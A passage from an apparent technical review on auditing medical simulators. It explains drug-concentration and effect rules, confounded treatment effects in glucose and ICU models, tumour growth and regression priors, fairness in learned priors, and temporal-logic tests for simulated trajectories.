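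Suppose a rollout shows 8 mg/L at 12 hours. For the concentration to fall only from 10 to 8 mg/L, k would have to be 0.0186 per hour, giving a half-life of about 37 hours and a clearance of 0.93 L/h. That is less than a fifth of the expected clearance, but kidney failure could explain it if the drug leaves the body in the urine. The checker should look for other evidence of kidney failure in the simulated state, such as high creatinine.

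If the rollout shows 12 mg/L at 12 hours with no further dose, the trajectory breaks conservation of mass. At that concentration the patient's body would contain 600 mg of the drug, but the patient received only 500 mg. No kidney disease can explain the extra 100 mg.

This verdict assumes a fixed volume and immediate mixing, which are both approximations. In the first minutes after an injection, most of the drug is still in the blood and the organs with the richest blood supply, so the concentration in a sample can be several times dose/V. Models with two or three compartments account for this by tracking the exchange between blood and tissues. A swallowed drug takes time to absorb, so its concentration rises before it falls. The volume can also change during an illness, for example when a patient with sepsis retains litres of fluid. For some drugs, the fraction removed per unit time is not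 constant either. The enzymes that break down alcohol and the epilepsy drug phenytoin become saturated, and above that point a small increase in dose can raise the concentration a lot.

Blood levels can even rise without a new dose. Dialysis removes some drugs from the blood faster than the tissues release them, and when the session ends, the tissues refill the blood. The total amount in the body has not increased, so the hard rule should apply to that total:

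amount now ≤ amount one step ago + drug that entered during the step.

A simulator that tracks only blood concentration has to estimate the amount of drug in the body from an uncertain volume of distribution, so its checker needs to allow a margin of error. A smaller volume than expected could explain a high starting concentration, but not a rise from 10 to 12 mg/L hours after a single injection.

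Repeated doses add up. If the patient receives 500 mg every 12 hours, 30% of each peak remains when the next dose arrives. The peaks are 10, 13.0 and 13.9 mg/L, and they level off at

(dose/V) / (1 − e^(−kτ)) = 10 / (1 − 0.30) = 14.3 mg/L,

where τ is the interval between doses. With the clearance of 0.93 L/h, 80% remains each time, and the peaks climb for about eight days towards 50 mg/L. A simulator with the wrong clearance can thus look reasonable after the first dose and be wrong by a factor of more than three a week later.

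With repeated doses, a mass rule that compares the concentration with the total drug ever given becomes too loose. After ten doses the patient has received 5,000 mg, so that rule would allow 100 mg/L. The step-by-step rule stays tight because it accounts for the drug the simulated body has already removed.

### From concentration to effect

More drug usually means more effect, but only up to a point. The standard description is the Emax equation:

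E = Emax × C / (EC50 + C).

Emax is the largest effect the drug can produce, and EC50 is the concentration that produces half of it. In *Personalized Medication Planning via Direct Domain Modeling and LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Vernik, Tuisov and colleagues use this equation in a program that plans treatment from up to 28 drugs, with separate values for each drug, site in the body and patient.

Suppose the drug in the example lowers blood pressure, with an Emax of 40 mmHg and an EC50 of 5 mg/L. At 10 mg/L it lowers the pressure by 26.7 mmHg. Doubling the concentration to 20 mg/L lowers it by 32 mmHg, only 5.3 more. Because of this *saturation*, a simulator that extended the early part of the curve in a straight line would greatly overstate the effect of a high dose. Saturation also makes the effect decline more slowly than the concentration. Between the injection and the twelfth hour, the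 concentration falls by 70%, but the effect falls by only 44%, from 26.7 to 15 mmHg.

The equation does not include a delay between a drug's concentration and its effect. Some drugs, such as norepinephrine, act within a minute or two of reaching the blood. Warfarin, which prevents clots, takes days because it stops the liver from making working clotting factors and the existing ones have to run out first. A checker that required an immediate response would reject a correct simulation of warfarin.

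With *tolerance*, the same concentration has less effect over time. A continuous infusion of nitroglycerin, which widens blood vessels, can lose much of its effect within a day. In the equation, EC50 rises or Emax falls, so a fixed curve fitted to the first hours would be wrong by the next day.

Drugs also interact. One drug can slow the removal of another, which is a second possible explanation for the half-life of 37 hours. Two drugs can also act on the same function. For example, opioids and benzodiazepines both depress breathing. Vernik and colleagues add up the drugs' separate Emax effects, which is simple, but the total can exceed what is possible. If the program treated 10 mg/L of the blood pressure drug as two drugs at 5 mg/L each, the predicted effect would rise from 26.7 to 40 mmHg. Drugs that compete for the same receptor need a joint equation.

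The table sorts the rules by how firmly a checker can apply them.

| Rule | Status | What can look like a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The body gains no drug without a source | Hard | Blood level rebounding after dialysis |
| Concentration is never negative | Hard | Nothing in a real patient |
| A dose has no effect before the patient receives it | Hard | A nurse charting the dose late |
| Clearance and volume lie near typical values | Uncertain | Organ failure; another drug; fluid retention |
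| The effect begins after the usual delay | Uncertain | Slow absorption |
| The effect follows the usual Emax curve | Uncertain | Tolerance; severe illness |
| The drug moves its target in the expected direction | Usually reliable | A meal or another treatment at the same time |

Uncertain quantities are better written as distributions than as single numbers. Liu, Qiu and Wang (2026), in *Physiologically Informed Deep Learning*, simulated 1,000 virtual patients by drawing each one's clearance and volumes from log-normal distributions, which never produce a negative value and allow a few unusually high ones. The distribution has to come from patients like those being simulated. A median clearance of 5 L/h with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the logarithmic scale might suit people with healthy kidneys, but a clearance of 0.93 L/h is more than five standard deviations below that median. A checker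 using this distribution would treat the low clearance of kidney failure as practically impossible.

Even a good distribution gives little information about one person. *A risk-aware individualized blood pressure target to avoid hypotension in surgery* (2026) notes that population models of the response to norepinephrine predict individual patients poorly, and proposes calibrating the model from a few minutes of the patient's own blood pressure readings. Individual differences matter for planning because the assumed clearance changed the predicted benefit of a higher dose in Han and colleagues' tumour experiment.

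### The direction of an effect

Causal asymmetries are the last of Chen and Zhu's four rule families. The most useful causal asymmetries are sign rules. Other things equal, insulin should lower blood glucose and a vasopressor should raise blood pressure.

A single trajectory cannot test a sign rule. Someone's glucose may rise after an insulin injection because they have also eaten lunch, and it would have risen further without the insulin. The test needs two rollouts that start from the same patient and differ only in the dose:

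glucose with more insulin − glucose with less insulin ≤ 0.

The two rollouts should also share their random draws, so that chance does not hide a small effect. Lyu and colleagues did this in their intensive-care simulator, and the simulated futures were identical up to the drug order. Sharing the draws also enforces the rule that a dose has no effect before the patient receives it.

### How hospital records reverse the sign

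Confounding can make a helpful drug look harmful, because sicker patients receive more of it. In the invented example below, a vasopressor raises mean arterial pressure by 10 mmHg in every patient. Doctors give it to 90 of the 100 sicker patients but only 10 of the other 100.

| Patients | Number treated | Mean pressure with the drug (mmHg) | Mean pressure without it (mmHg) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
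| 100 less sick | 10 | 85 | 75 | +10 |
| 100 sicker | 90 | 60 | 50 | +10 |
| All 200 | 100 | 62.5 | 72.5 | −10 |

A model that cannot distinguish the two groups learns that the drug lowers blood pressure by 10 mmHg. This matches the records and helps with forecasting, since a patient on the drug is likely to have low pressure. It becomes an error when someone uses the model to predict the effect of giving the drug.

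Adding severity to the data helps only if the record measures it accurately. If the record puts one patient in five in the wrong severity group, regardless of treatment, the drug still appears to lower the pressure by 6.6 mmHg within each recorded group. Real records omit much of what guides a doctor, including how the patient looks.

In the intensive-care records used by *Estimating Individual Treatment Effects with Time-Varying Confounders* (2020), patients' average blood pressure after a vasopressor was still far below 70 mmHg, which could suggest that the drug does nothing. The paper's adjusted model predicted a normal average pressure, and the researchers took this as a sign of the drug's benefit. But these patients did receive the drug, so a prediction well above their measured pressures could also be a forecasting error. *Debiasing the estimate of treatment effect on the treated with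 time-varying counfounders* (2022) more naturally compares the patients' measured pressures with a modelled course without treatment. Pressure rose relative to that course, though nobody could check the modelled course against observations.

Lyu and colleagues tested their simulator on 1,000 patients whose mean pressure had just fallen below 65 mmHg. When they added a norepinephrine order to the record, the predicted chance that the next pressure reading within the hour would reach 65 fell by 1.4 percentage points. The effect is small but has the wrong sign. A conventional machine-learning model, which they trained on the same kind of data and queried with and without the drug, predicted a fall of 14.7 points. The similar failure in a very different model suggests that the records are at least partly the cause.

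Their potassium test shows how specific the misleading clue can be. Among 221 patients with high potassium, an insulin order, which should lower potassium, raised the predicted chance of a reading below 5.5 mmol/L by 1.8 percentage points. An order for potassium chloride, which adds potassium, raised it by 1.3 percentage points. A possible explanation, according to the researchers, is that doctors order potassium for such patients when they think the high reading is false, caused by red blood cells bursting in the sample tube and releasing their potassium. The next sample would then show a lower value, and the model would associate the order with the fall.

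Side effects are easier to learn, because doctors rarely order a drug to obtain them. In the same patients, insulin raised the predicted chance of low glucose by 3.1 points, while no other drug tested raised it by more than 0.6.

*FlatASCEND* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) tested ten drug effects in a simulator trained on MIMIC-IV, using 500 patients for each. Four effects went in the direction that pharmacology predicts and four went in the wrong direction. The other two matched the circumstances in which doctors give the drug. The researchers count this as a kind of success, but it could mislead someone choosing a treatment.

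One failure was that adding insulin raised the simulated glucose. In a smaller experiment with 200 patients, scrambling the order of each patient's history halved the correct effect of steroids on glucose but left the wrong effect of insulin about the same. The model had apparently learned to associate insulin with high glucose regardless of the patient's condition.

### Insulin and glucose forecasts

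Blood glucose is the best-studied case. People with type 1 diabetes wear sensors that report glucose every five minutes, and their pumps record every dose of insulin. It is also well known that insulin lowers glucose and food raises it. But people take insulin when their glucose is high or before eating, and automated pumps deliver more when glucose is rising.

Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, measured the resulting errors on virtual patients from the UVA/PADOVA simulator, where the true effect of a changed dose is known. They trained forecasting models on ordinary days under a simulated automated pump. For 20 virtual patients outside the training data, they then changed the background insulin, which the pump delivers continuously, or added a *bolus*, a single larger dose. They compared the predicted change in glucose four hours later with the change in the simulator.

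For background insulin, six of the seven models predicted the right direction of glucose change in 4.7% to 9.5% of cases. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so the models had learned the effect backwards. For boluses, the same six models were right in 48% to 86% of cases. The seventh, DLinear, forecasts each variable separately, so changing the insulin could not change its glucose forecast.

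Much of this comes from the training data. On ordinary days, more insulin was followed by higher glucose (correlation about +0.45). When the researchers changed the insulin themselves, the correlation was below −0.9. The misleading pattern was much steeper for background insulin than for boluses. In the ordinary data, each extra unit of background insulin went with a rise of 65.5 mg/dL, but its true effect was a fall of 11.5 mg/dL. Each extra unit of bolus insulin went with a rise of 7.5 mg/dL, but its true effect was a fall of 3.3 mg/dL.

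To choose a good dose, a planner needs to predict the size of an effect as well as its direction. ARIMAX, a simple statistical model, had the best score for the direction of bolus effects (86%), but it picked the best of 14 bolus options in only 6% of episodes, about as often as a random choice would. The most successful model at this task picked the best option in 31% of episodes. The single dose that worked best on average, identified with hindsight, was the best choice in 47.5%. The scoring stopped after four hours, so it ignored any later low glucose and may have favoured large doses.

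Reversed responses also appear in models trained on data from real people. In *PMB-NN*, Zhang, Que and Wang (2026) trained forecasting models on six to eight weeks of data from each of 25 people with type 1 diabetes. When a person's glucose was at least 180 mg/dL, the researchers added a two-unit insulin bolus to the model's input and checked whether the forecast fell or stayed the same. The table compares the results with ordinary forecasting error, measured on periods with complete insulin records.

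| Model | Median error at 30 minutes (mg/dL) | Share of forecasts that fell or stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| GRU (recurrent network) | 15.81 | 0.11 |
| Transformer | 16.03 | 0.41 |
| TCN (convolutional network) | 16.23 | 0.71 |
| PMB-NN (TCN trained with physiological equations) | 16.24 | 0.85 |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 17.52 | 0.01 |
| Physiological equations alone | 18.89 | 1.00 |

The most accurate model on these periods got the effect of insulin backwards in nearly nine out of ten tests. The equations passed every time because their form fixes the signs, but they had the largest error. The test is lenient, since a model that ignores insulin passes it. Two units of insulin typically lower an adult's glucose by tens of mg/dL over several hours, but they lowered even the hybrid model's one-hour forecast by only 3.9 mg/dL.

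Forecasting error is a poor measure of how well a model predicts treatment response, because glucose changes slowly and the last few readings predict the next half hour well. *The Driver-Blindness Phenomenon* (Shakeri, 2025) reviewed how much forecasts improve when models also receive insulin and meal data. The gain was typically 5% to 10% at 30 minutes and 10% to 20% at 60 minutes, and in one study removing these inputs slightly improved the forecasts. Part of the problem is that people log meals late or not at all, and their carbohydrate estimates can be wrong by 20% to 40%. A model can reduce its average error by giving such inputs little weight, but it then predicts almost the same glucose levels for every dose.

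Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023), in *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, examined how the error affects treatment advice. They trained two similar networks on six weeks of data from one patient. One received insulin and meals as raw inputs, and the other received them through a layer that imitates their gradual absorption. The networks' typical errors for 30-minute predictions were nearly identical (21.4 and 21.7 mg/dL), but the first had wrongly learned that insulin raises glucose.

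The researchers then used each network to recommend extra insulin in simulated replays of five periods after meals. The first never recommended any, because in its predictions more insulin made things worse. The second network's recommendations raised the share of time the patient's glucose spent in the target range from 60.9% to 80.7%. Five replays from one patient are too few to show how often this happens, but in this case forecasting error could not have identified the safer model.

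Prendin and colleagues detected the reversal with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. *Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes*, a review, cautions that these estimates can depend on time lags and on correlations between inputs. Changing the dose and rerunning the model is a more direct test, and a planner will use the model in the same way.

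Learned models can pass this test. *Global Deep Forecasting with Patient-Specific Pharmacokinetics* (2023) describes a network that receives each dose as a concentration curve. Its glucose forecasts rose when the researchers removed the insulin boluses and fell when they multiplied the boluses by ten. However, a tenfold dose is a very easy test, and the result does not show whether the network could distinguish between two similar doses.

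Dolatpour Fathkouhi, Lee and Shakeri (2026) gave another network smoothed doses in *Interventional Flow Matching*, but its simulated treatment responses were still poor. On virtual patients, it scored 0.48 out of 1 for the direction of insulin and carbohydrate effects and 0.002 for ranking doses. Training it with a penalty for effects with the wrong sign raised these scores to about 0.94 and 0.92. But the typical forecasting error at two hours rose from 18.3 to between 23 and 25 mg/dL, so choosing a model by forecasting error alone would have favoured the version with the worse treatment responses.

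### When a reversal is real

Some drugs have the opposite of their usual effect in certain patients. Epinephrine normally raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, but it also widens some of them, so it can lower the pressure in a patient who has taken an alpha-blocker, which prevents the narrowing. Dobutamine strengthens the heartbeat, but in a patient whose thickened heart muscle obstructs the outflow of blood, a stronger beat can worsen the obstruction and make blood pressure fall.

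The same is true of some ventilator settings. Raising the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths can improve oxygen levels by reopening collapsed areas, or worsen oxygen levels by overstretching healthy ones. Lyu and colleagues' simulator predicted lower oxygen after such an increase, but they noted that the real response varies between patients. This prediction is therefore weaker evidence of an error than the one for norepinephrine.

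Later treatment can also reverse an effect. If insulin drives a patient's glucose too low, a nurse may give dextrose, and two hours later the glucose may be higher than it would have been without the insulin. A model can therefore be correct in predicting both that insulin lowers glucose and that "insulin followed by usual care" raises it at that hour. A test of the drug itself must keep meals and all other treatments the same in both rollouts. Lyu and colleagues let care continue as the model predicted, so their results include the effects of any later treatment.

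Measurement can make a drug's effect look reversed when no reversal happened in the body. In Lyu and colleagues' test on patients with low glucose, a simulated future counted only if it included a new glucose reading within the hour. A dextrose order raised the share of futures with such a reading from 35% to 48%, so part of the apparent effect could come from which futures were counted.

Sign rules should therefore be strong priors with named exceptions, such as epinephrine after an alpha-blocker, and the simulated state must include whatever triggers each exception. A checker should also check how often the effect reverses. One patient whose pressure falls on norepinephrine may have a failing heart that cannot pump against the narrowed vessels, but that is unlikely to explain a fall in the average prediction across 1,000 patients.

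## Writing priors for how diseases progress

Drug rules cover the hours or days after a dose. Over months or years, the course of the disease matters more, but few hard physiological rules govern it, so a checker has to rely mostly on *progression priors*. These describe how fast a disease usually develops, the order in which its stages tend to occur and how often it reverses.

The test for unusual disease courses is how often they appear, because a single one, unlike a breach of a hard rule, doesn't prove the simulator wrong. If one patient in 1,000 follows some course, a correct simulator should produce it about ten times in 10,000 rollouts, and a simulator that never produces it is also wrong.

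A prior has to be tested on many patients, because each real patient follows only one of the possible courses. *Machine learning for comprehensive forecasting of Alzheimer’s Disease progression* (Fisher, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes an early simulator built from 18 months of data on 1,909 patients. The researchers simulated each test patient 100 times and calculated how many standard deviations the real measurement lay from the simulated average. If the simulated spread is right, these scores should average 0 across patients, with a standard deviation of 1. For most variables, they found no significant departure from these values.

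### Growth laws and doubling times

The simplest law of tumour growth assumes that the tumour grows by a constant fraction per unit of time, which makes its volume grow exponentially:

V(t) = V₀ × e^(rt).

The volume doubles every 0.693/r days. Scans usually give a diameter, and the volume of a roughly spherical tumour rises with the cube of its diameter, so

doubling time = days between scans × 0.693 / (3 × ln(d₂/d₁)).

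Suppose a simulated tumour's diameter doubles from 10 to 20 mm in 30 days. Its volume then grows by a factor of 2³ = 8, which is three doublings, or one every 10 days.

This would be slow for Burkitt lymphoma, which can double in two or three days, and ordinary for some testicular cancers, which double in 10 to 30 days. It would be implausibly fast for a typical breast or lung cancer, which takes months to double, and even more so for most prostate cancers, which take years. Radiologists who see a lung nodule double in less than 20 days usually suspect an infection.

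A prior can express this as a distribution for each tumour type. Suppose doubling times for one type of lung cancer follow a log-normal distribution with a median of 200 days and a standard deviation of 0.7 on the log scale. A doubling time of 10 days is then 4.3 standard deviations below the median, and about one tumour in 100,000 would grow that fast or faster.

Exponential growth cannot continue for long. A 10 mm tumour that doubled every 100 days would reach 163 litres in five years, about twice the volume of the patient. The Gompertz law avoids this by slowing the growth as the tumour approaches a ceiling K:

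dV/dt = b × V × ln(K/V).

With a ceiling of one litre and the same initial growth rate, the tumour reaches about 0.24 litres, or 77 mm in diameter, after five years. By then its doubling time has lengthened from 100 days to more than 530. A checker based on a fixed doubling time would wrongly flag this slowdown.

### Changes that do not reverse

Some states are *absorbing*, which means that a patient who enters one never leaves it. Death is the clearest case:

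p(sₜ₊₁ = dead | sₜ = dead, aₜ) = 1 for every treatment aₜ.

A dead patient stays dead. This is a hard rule, provided that "dead" excludes a cardiac arrest from which doctors may still revive the patient. Most other changes that people call irreversible need more care.

| Change | Can it reverse? | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Death | No | Hard |
| Removal of an organ | The original organ never returns, but a transplant can replace its function | Hard for the organ, not for its function |
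| Removal of part of the liver | Yes, the rest usually grows to compensate | Prior on the speed of regrowth |
| Death of brain cells | Hardly at all | Strong prior |
| Shrinkage of the brain on a scan | Partly, for example after rehydration or months without alcohol | Prior |
| Scar in the heart muscle after a heart attack | Hardly at all | Strong prior |
| Scarring of the liver | Often partly, for example after a cure for hepatitis C | Prior on the speed of recovery |

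Brain volume on a scan can rise even though dead neurons do not come back, because volume also depends on water. A rule that volume can never rise, a common mistake illustrated by the brain rows, would reject real patients' trajectories.

### When a tumour shrinks without treatment

Chen and Zhu's example of a clinical hallucination is an event that doctors have documented many times and call spontaneous regression. *Evidence for immortality and autonomy in animal cancer models* puts its overall frequency between one in 60,000 and one in 140,000 cancers.

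That estimate is probably too low. It rests on published case reports, and doctors do not publish every case. *Fever therapy revisited* counts only one or two dozen reports a year. Most patients also receive treatment, so their tumours have no chance to regress without it. *Spontaneous Tumor Regression and Reversion* reports that the surgeon Warren Cole, who had studied such cases since the 1950s, thought regression was far more common than one in 80,000 to 100,000.

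Clinical trials give a better denominator because everyone in the untreated group has regular scans. *Meta-analysis of regression of advanced solid tumors in patients receiving placebo* (2016) combined 61 trials and found that tumours responded in 1.95% of 7,676 patients who received a placebo or no cancer treatment. *Objective response rate of placebo in randomized controlled trials of anticancer medicines* (Sachdev, Sharpe and colleagues, 2023) covered 45 trials. Bishal Gyawali, one of the researchers, says in OICR's *Can tumours shrink with a placebo alone?* that about 1% of patients responded, and almost none of their tumours disappeared completely.

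The trial figures are more than 1,000 times higher than the case-report figures, partly because the trials count a milder event. Under the usual criteria, a tumour counts as responding if its diameter falls by at least 30%, which removes about two-thirds of its volume. A doctor would be more likely to publish a case in which the cancer vanished.

The rate of spontaneous regression also varies widely between cancers, and neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer of the developing nervous system, is the extreme case. According to *Regressive Neuroblastoma*, about half of localised neuroblastomas in infants regress without treatment. *How frequent is spontaneous remission of neuroblastomas?* (Carlsen, 1990) found documented regression in less than 2% of all Danish neuroblastoma cases between 1943 and 1980.

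Part of the gap comes from which patients were observed. Brodeur (2018), in *Spontaneous regression of neuroblastoma*, considers mass screening the strongest evidence for regression, and screening finds tumours that would otherwise have vanished unnoticed. A simulator trained on hospital records would miss these patients. Tumours can also regress after early growth. *Spontaneous regression of a > 5cm infant neuroblastoma* describes one that tripled in volume and then regressed without treatment.

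Melanoma regresses partially far more often than completely. *Melanoma-Bearing Libechov Minipig (MeLiM)* reports partial regression in about 20% of primary human melanomas, but only 57 described cases of complete regression between 1866 and 2009. Once melanoma has spread, about 0.23% of cases regress, according to *Evidence for immortality and autonomy in animal cancer models*. *What Can Trigger Spontaneous Regression of Breast Cancer?* lists kidney cancer among the cancers in which doctors most often report regression, but a count of case reports doesn't give one patient's chance of regression.

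Some apparent regressions have another cause. Radiotherapy and immunotherapy can keep shrinking a tumour after the last dose, so the simulated state has to include past treatment. After radiotherapy to the brain, inflammation can make a tumour look larger on a scan and then subside without new treatment. Steroids reduce the swelling around brain tumours and kill some lymphoma cells, even when doctors prescribe them for another reason. Gyawali suggests that steroids may explain why about 7% of patients on placebo responded in prostate cancer trials.

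Measurement error can also look like a response. If each diameter measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10%, an unchanged tumour will seem to shrink by 30% or more in about 0.7% of scan pairs. Trials reduce this risk by measuring several tumours and often repeating the scan. The diagnosis can be wrong too. *The outcome of watchful waiting in patients with previously treated follicular lymphoma* reports that 11% of patients with this slow-growing cancer had a spontaneous regression after an apparent relapse, but the researchers acknowledge that some relapses not confirmed by another biopsy may not have been cancer.

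A tumour that shrinks without treatment therefore breaks neither a hard rule nor a homeostatic bound, though this is rare for most cancers. A progression prior must allow for it, but the log-normal distribution of doubling times above does not, because it produces only positive doubling times. Using that distribution alone accidentally imposes a hard rule that every untreated tumour grows. The prior can instead include a separate probability of regression, or put the distribution on the growth rate r, which can be negative.

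### How wrong is a regression rate of 2%?

Suppose a simulator makes the tumour regress in 2% of untreated rollouts, but the true rate is one in 100,000. The simulator then produces 2,000 times as many regressions as it should, even though each of those trajectories could belong to a real patient.

A test of 150 rollouts, each for a different patient, can reveal the error. The simulator would produce about three regressions, while at the true rate the chance of seeing two or more would be about one in a million. Even if case reports had missed 95% of all regressions, the true rate would be only one in 5,000, and the simulator's rate would still be 100 times too high.

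However, the same 2% can be right or even too low for a different cancer or a different definition of regression.

| Event in untreated patients | Observed rate | Expected in 10,000 rollouts | A simulator that produces 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published regression, all cancers | About 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 2,000 times too many |
| Regression of melanoma that has spread | 0.23% | 23 | 9 times too many |
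| Measured response on placebo, advanced solid tumours | 1.95% | 195 | About right |
| Regression of follicular lymphoma after relapse | 11% | 1,100 | 5 to 6 times too few |
| Regression of localised neuroblastoma in infants | About 50% | 5,000 | 25 times too few |

A usable prior must therefore specify the cancer, the patients and the amount of shrinkage that counts. It should also specify whether the simulator predicts the tumour's actual size or its measured size, because only predictions of measured size should include measurement error.

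### How current simulators encode progression

Three recent simulators, CLARITY, Brain-WM and Delphi-2M, learn disease progression from patients' scans or records and contain no explicit law of tumour growth. Their developers tested different parts of progression.

Unlike MeWM, *CLARITY* (Ding, Zou and colleagues, 2025) simulates cancer under treatment without generating scans. It compresses an MRI scan into a list of numbers, called a latent state. It then predicts the latent state at the next scan from the current latent state, the patient's clinical data, the proposed treatment and the time between scans. Training brings this prediction closer to the latent state of the real later scan. It also encourages the model to predict similar changes for treatments with similar descriptions, which acts as a weak prior about drugs.

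The training objective does not require the tumour to stay the same over an interval of zero days, or two 30-day steps to agree with one 60-day step, as they would under the exponential or Gompertz law. Checking these two properties would be an easy way to test whether the model has learned a consistent speed of progression.

Ding and colleagues instead tested survival prediction and treatment choice. In a dataset of 203 patients with brain tumours, CLARITY had a C-index of 0.794, meaning it correctly ranked about 79% of comparable pairs of patients by survival. The best conventional survival model reached 0.713. Two experts also compared CLARITY's recommendations with the treatments that doctors had given in 40 cases, without knowing which was which. They judged CLARITY's recommendation equivalent or non-inferior in 60% of cases and better in 35%. However, an expert can approve of a treatment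 even if the simulated course behind it is unrealistic. The researchers did not test growth or regression rates, which would require a way to read tumour volume from the latent state.

*Brain-WM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) generates future MRI scans for patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. The researchers used 3,252 pairs of scans from 527 patients and held back a fifth of the patients for testing. During training, an extra component marks where the tumour will be in the later scan, which encourages the model to get the anatomy right as well as the image quality.

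The generated scans closely resembled the real ones, but a whole-brain comparison is a poor measure of how well a small tumour was predicted. A more relevant measure is the correlation between the tumour volume marked by the extra component and the true later volume, which was 0.81 for intervals of up to 90 days and 0.55 for intervals of more than 360 days. However, correlation is a lenient test of growth. A model that predicted twice the true volume for every tumour would have a perfect correlation, and one that predicted no change could also do well, because large tumours tend to stay large.

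Wang and colleagues found clearer progression errors in individual scans predicted by a rival model, TaDiff. In one case, it predicted that a tumour would expand within three days. Even a 10% increase in diameter over three days would mean the tumour's volume was doubling in about a week, whereas untreated glioblastomas typically take around seven weeks. In another case, TaDiff filled part of the cavity left by surgery with tumour that was absent from the real scan. A rule against any tumour there would be wrong, because glioblastomas often grow back beside the cavity. A checker would have to assess how fast and how far the tumour regrows.

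One of Brain-WM's five treatment categories combines active monitoring with participation in clinical trials, so the model has no category for untreated patients alone. A tumour that shrinks in the combined category may have regressed spontaneously or responded to an experimental drug. The model's regression rate under "monitoring" is therefore not directly comparable with the rates in the table above.

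Delphi-2M works with diagnoses instead of scans. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained it on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large health study. From a person's age, sex, lifestyle and past diagnoses, it calculates a rate λ for each of more than 1,000 diseases and for death. It draws a random waiting time for each, and the event with the shortest time happens next. The chance that event j comes first is

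λⱼ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ).

If the only possible events were diabetes at a rate of 0.02 per year, a heart attack at 0.01 and death at 0.01, diabetes would come first half the time. The program adds the drawn event to the patient's history, recalculates the rates and draws again. It records only the first diagnosis of each disease, so it can represent the order in which diseases appear but not recovery or relapse.

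Shmatko and colleagues tested whether Delphi-2M reproduces real disease frequencies, as a prior must. They used it to simulate the lives of more than 63,000 people from the age of 60, and the simulated disease rates between ages 70 and 75 closely matched the real ones. Predictions for individuals were much less certain. About 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct in the first year and less than 14% after 20 years, compared with 12% to 13% for predictions from age and sex alone.

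Some of the apparent disease progression in Delphi-2M comes from how UK Biobank collected the data. Participants had to be alive when they joined, mostly between the ages of 40 and 70, so the data contain no earlier deaths. Hospital records were also missing for some people. Delphi-2M predicts a rate of septicaemia, a severe blood infection, that is eight times as high in people with any other hospital record as in people without one. Sicker people go to hospital more, but part of the difference reflects which records were available. The researchers warn against treating the learned sequences as causes that doctors could act on.

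### Priors learned from unequal care

A prior learned from past patients also reflects the care they received. Chen and Zhu warn that a model might give underrepresented groups a worse prognosis because of inequities in health care, and that further training on its own simulations could amplify the error.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose 80% of patients survive five years with a treatment and 40% without it, regardless of their group. Doctors treat 90% of group A but only 60% of group B. Recorded survival is then

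- group A: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%
- group B: 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64%

A model that ignores treatment learns that group B has a survival rate 12 percentage points lower, although the disease is the same. Its survival forecast is 16 points too low for a patient in group B who will receive the treatment. If doctors then treat such patients less aggressively because their prognosis looks poor, the next set of records will seem to confirm the forecast.

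Real differences are harder to interpret. The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) notes that Black children with neuroblastoma are more likely to have high-risk disease and to die of it. Genetic differences may contribute, but so may poverty and unequal access to care. Removing the difference from a simulator could hide a real biological risk, but a simulator that keeps it could present the effects of poor care as biological.

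Removing race or income from the inputs does not solve the problem. Shmatko and colleagues did not give Delphi-2M the participants' ethnicity or neighbourhood deprivation, yet the disease rates it predicted differed by both. Past diagnoses and lifestyle carry some of the same information.

Adding data helps when a group is too small for the model to learn from. Fisher and colleagues' Alzheimer's cohort was 93% white, which leaves about 130 patients to represent everyone else. *Exploring the potential of generative artificial intelligence in medical image synthesis* (Khosravi, Purkayastha and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which synthetic data for underrepresented groups and rare diseases narrowed the fairness gap by 40%. But synthetic patients generated from unequal records will have the same unequal outcomes. In the example above, ten times as many patients from group B would only make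 the model more confident in the 64%.

Chen and Zhu propose "normative alignment", meaning that simulations should be ethically representative as well as physically possible, but they do not specify a procedure. A more concrete remedy is to model which treatment patients received, how late it began and whether they completed it. The simulator could then predict how the disease would progress in a patient from group B under full treatment. This works only to the extent that the records capture those details and enough similar patients in group B received full treatment.

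The right prior also depends on the question. A health service that wants to know how many hospital beds it will need should forecast outcomes under the care people actually get, including its inequalities. A doctor choosing a treatment needs to forecast the outcome under the care that patient will get. When nobody knows how much of a difference is biological, as with neuroblastoma, the simulator can run under both assumptions and show whether the choice of treatment changes.

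## Checking simulated trajectories against the rules

An auditor runs the simulator many times and counts how often its trajectories break the written rules. The count means little until the auditor has defined what qualifies as one failure and measured how often real patients' records break the same rules.

### Turning rules into tests

Hard rules and priors can both involve timing, which a limit on single values cannot express. Signal temporal logic, a notation engineers use to state conditions on changing quantities, expresses timing with two operators. G means "at every moment in this window", and F means "at some moment in this window".

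A mean arterial pressure of about 10 mmHg is survivable for minutes but not for many hours. For a 48-hour rollout with hourly steps, one possible test is

G[0,44] F[0,4] (mean pressure ≥ 20 mmHg or patient dead).

At every hour from 0 to 44, the pressure must reach 20 mmHg at that hour or within the next four, unless the patient has died by then. The checks stop at hour 44 so that the last four-hour window fits within the rollout. The threshold and time ranges are only illustrative.

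Suppose the simulated pressures from hour 0 are 55, 18, 14, 12, 15, 11 and 30 mmHg. People have briefly survived each of these pressures, so a check of single values passes them all. The trajectory fails the temporal test because none of the five readings from hour 1 to hour 5 reaches 20. The notation also gives the margin of failure. F takes the highest value in its window, and G takes the worst result over all hours. The highest value in the failing window is 18, so the trajectory fails by 2 mmHg. An auditor can use the margin to separate near misses, which rounding might explain, from gross errors.

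Each test should have three possible results: pass, fail and not testable. For example, checking that mean blood pressure lies between diastolic and systolic pressure requires all three values, but many simulators output only what hospital staff would have recorded. A simulator that rarely outputs all three has few chances to fail, so auditors should report how many tests could be run.

A count of rule violations should exclude values that a user supplied. When Yang and colleagues fixed the variables in their blood-chemistry equations in advance, they reported errors of exactly zero because the values were supplied, so this result does not measure the generator's accuracy.

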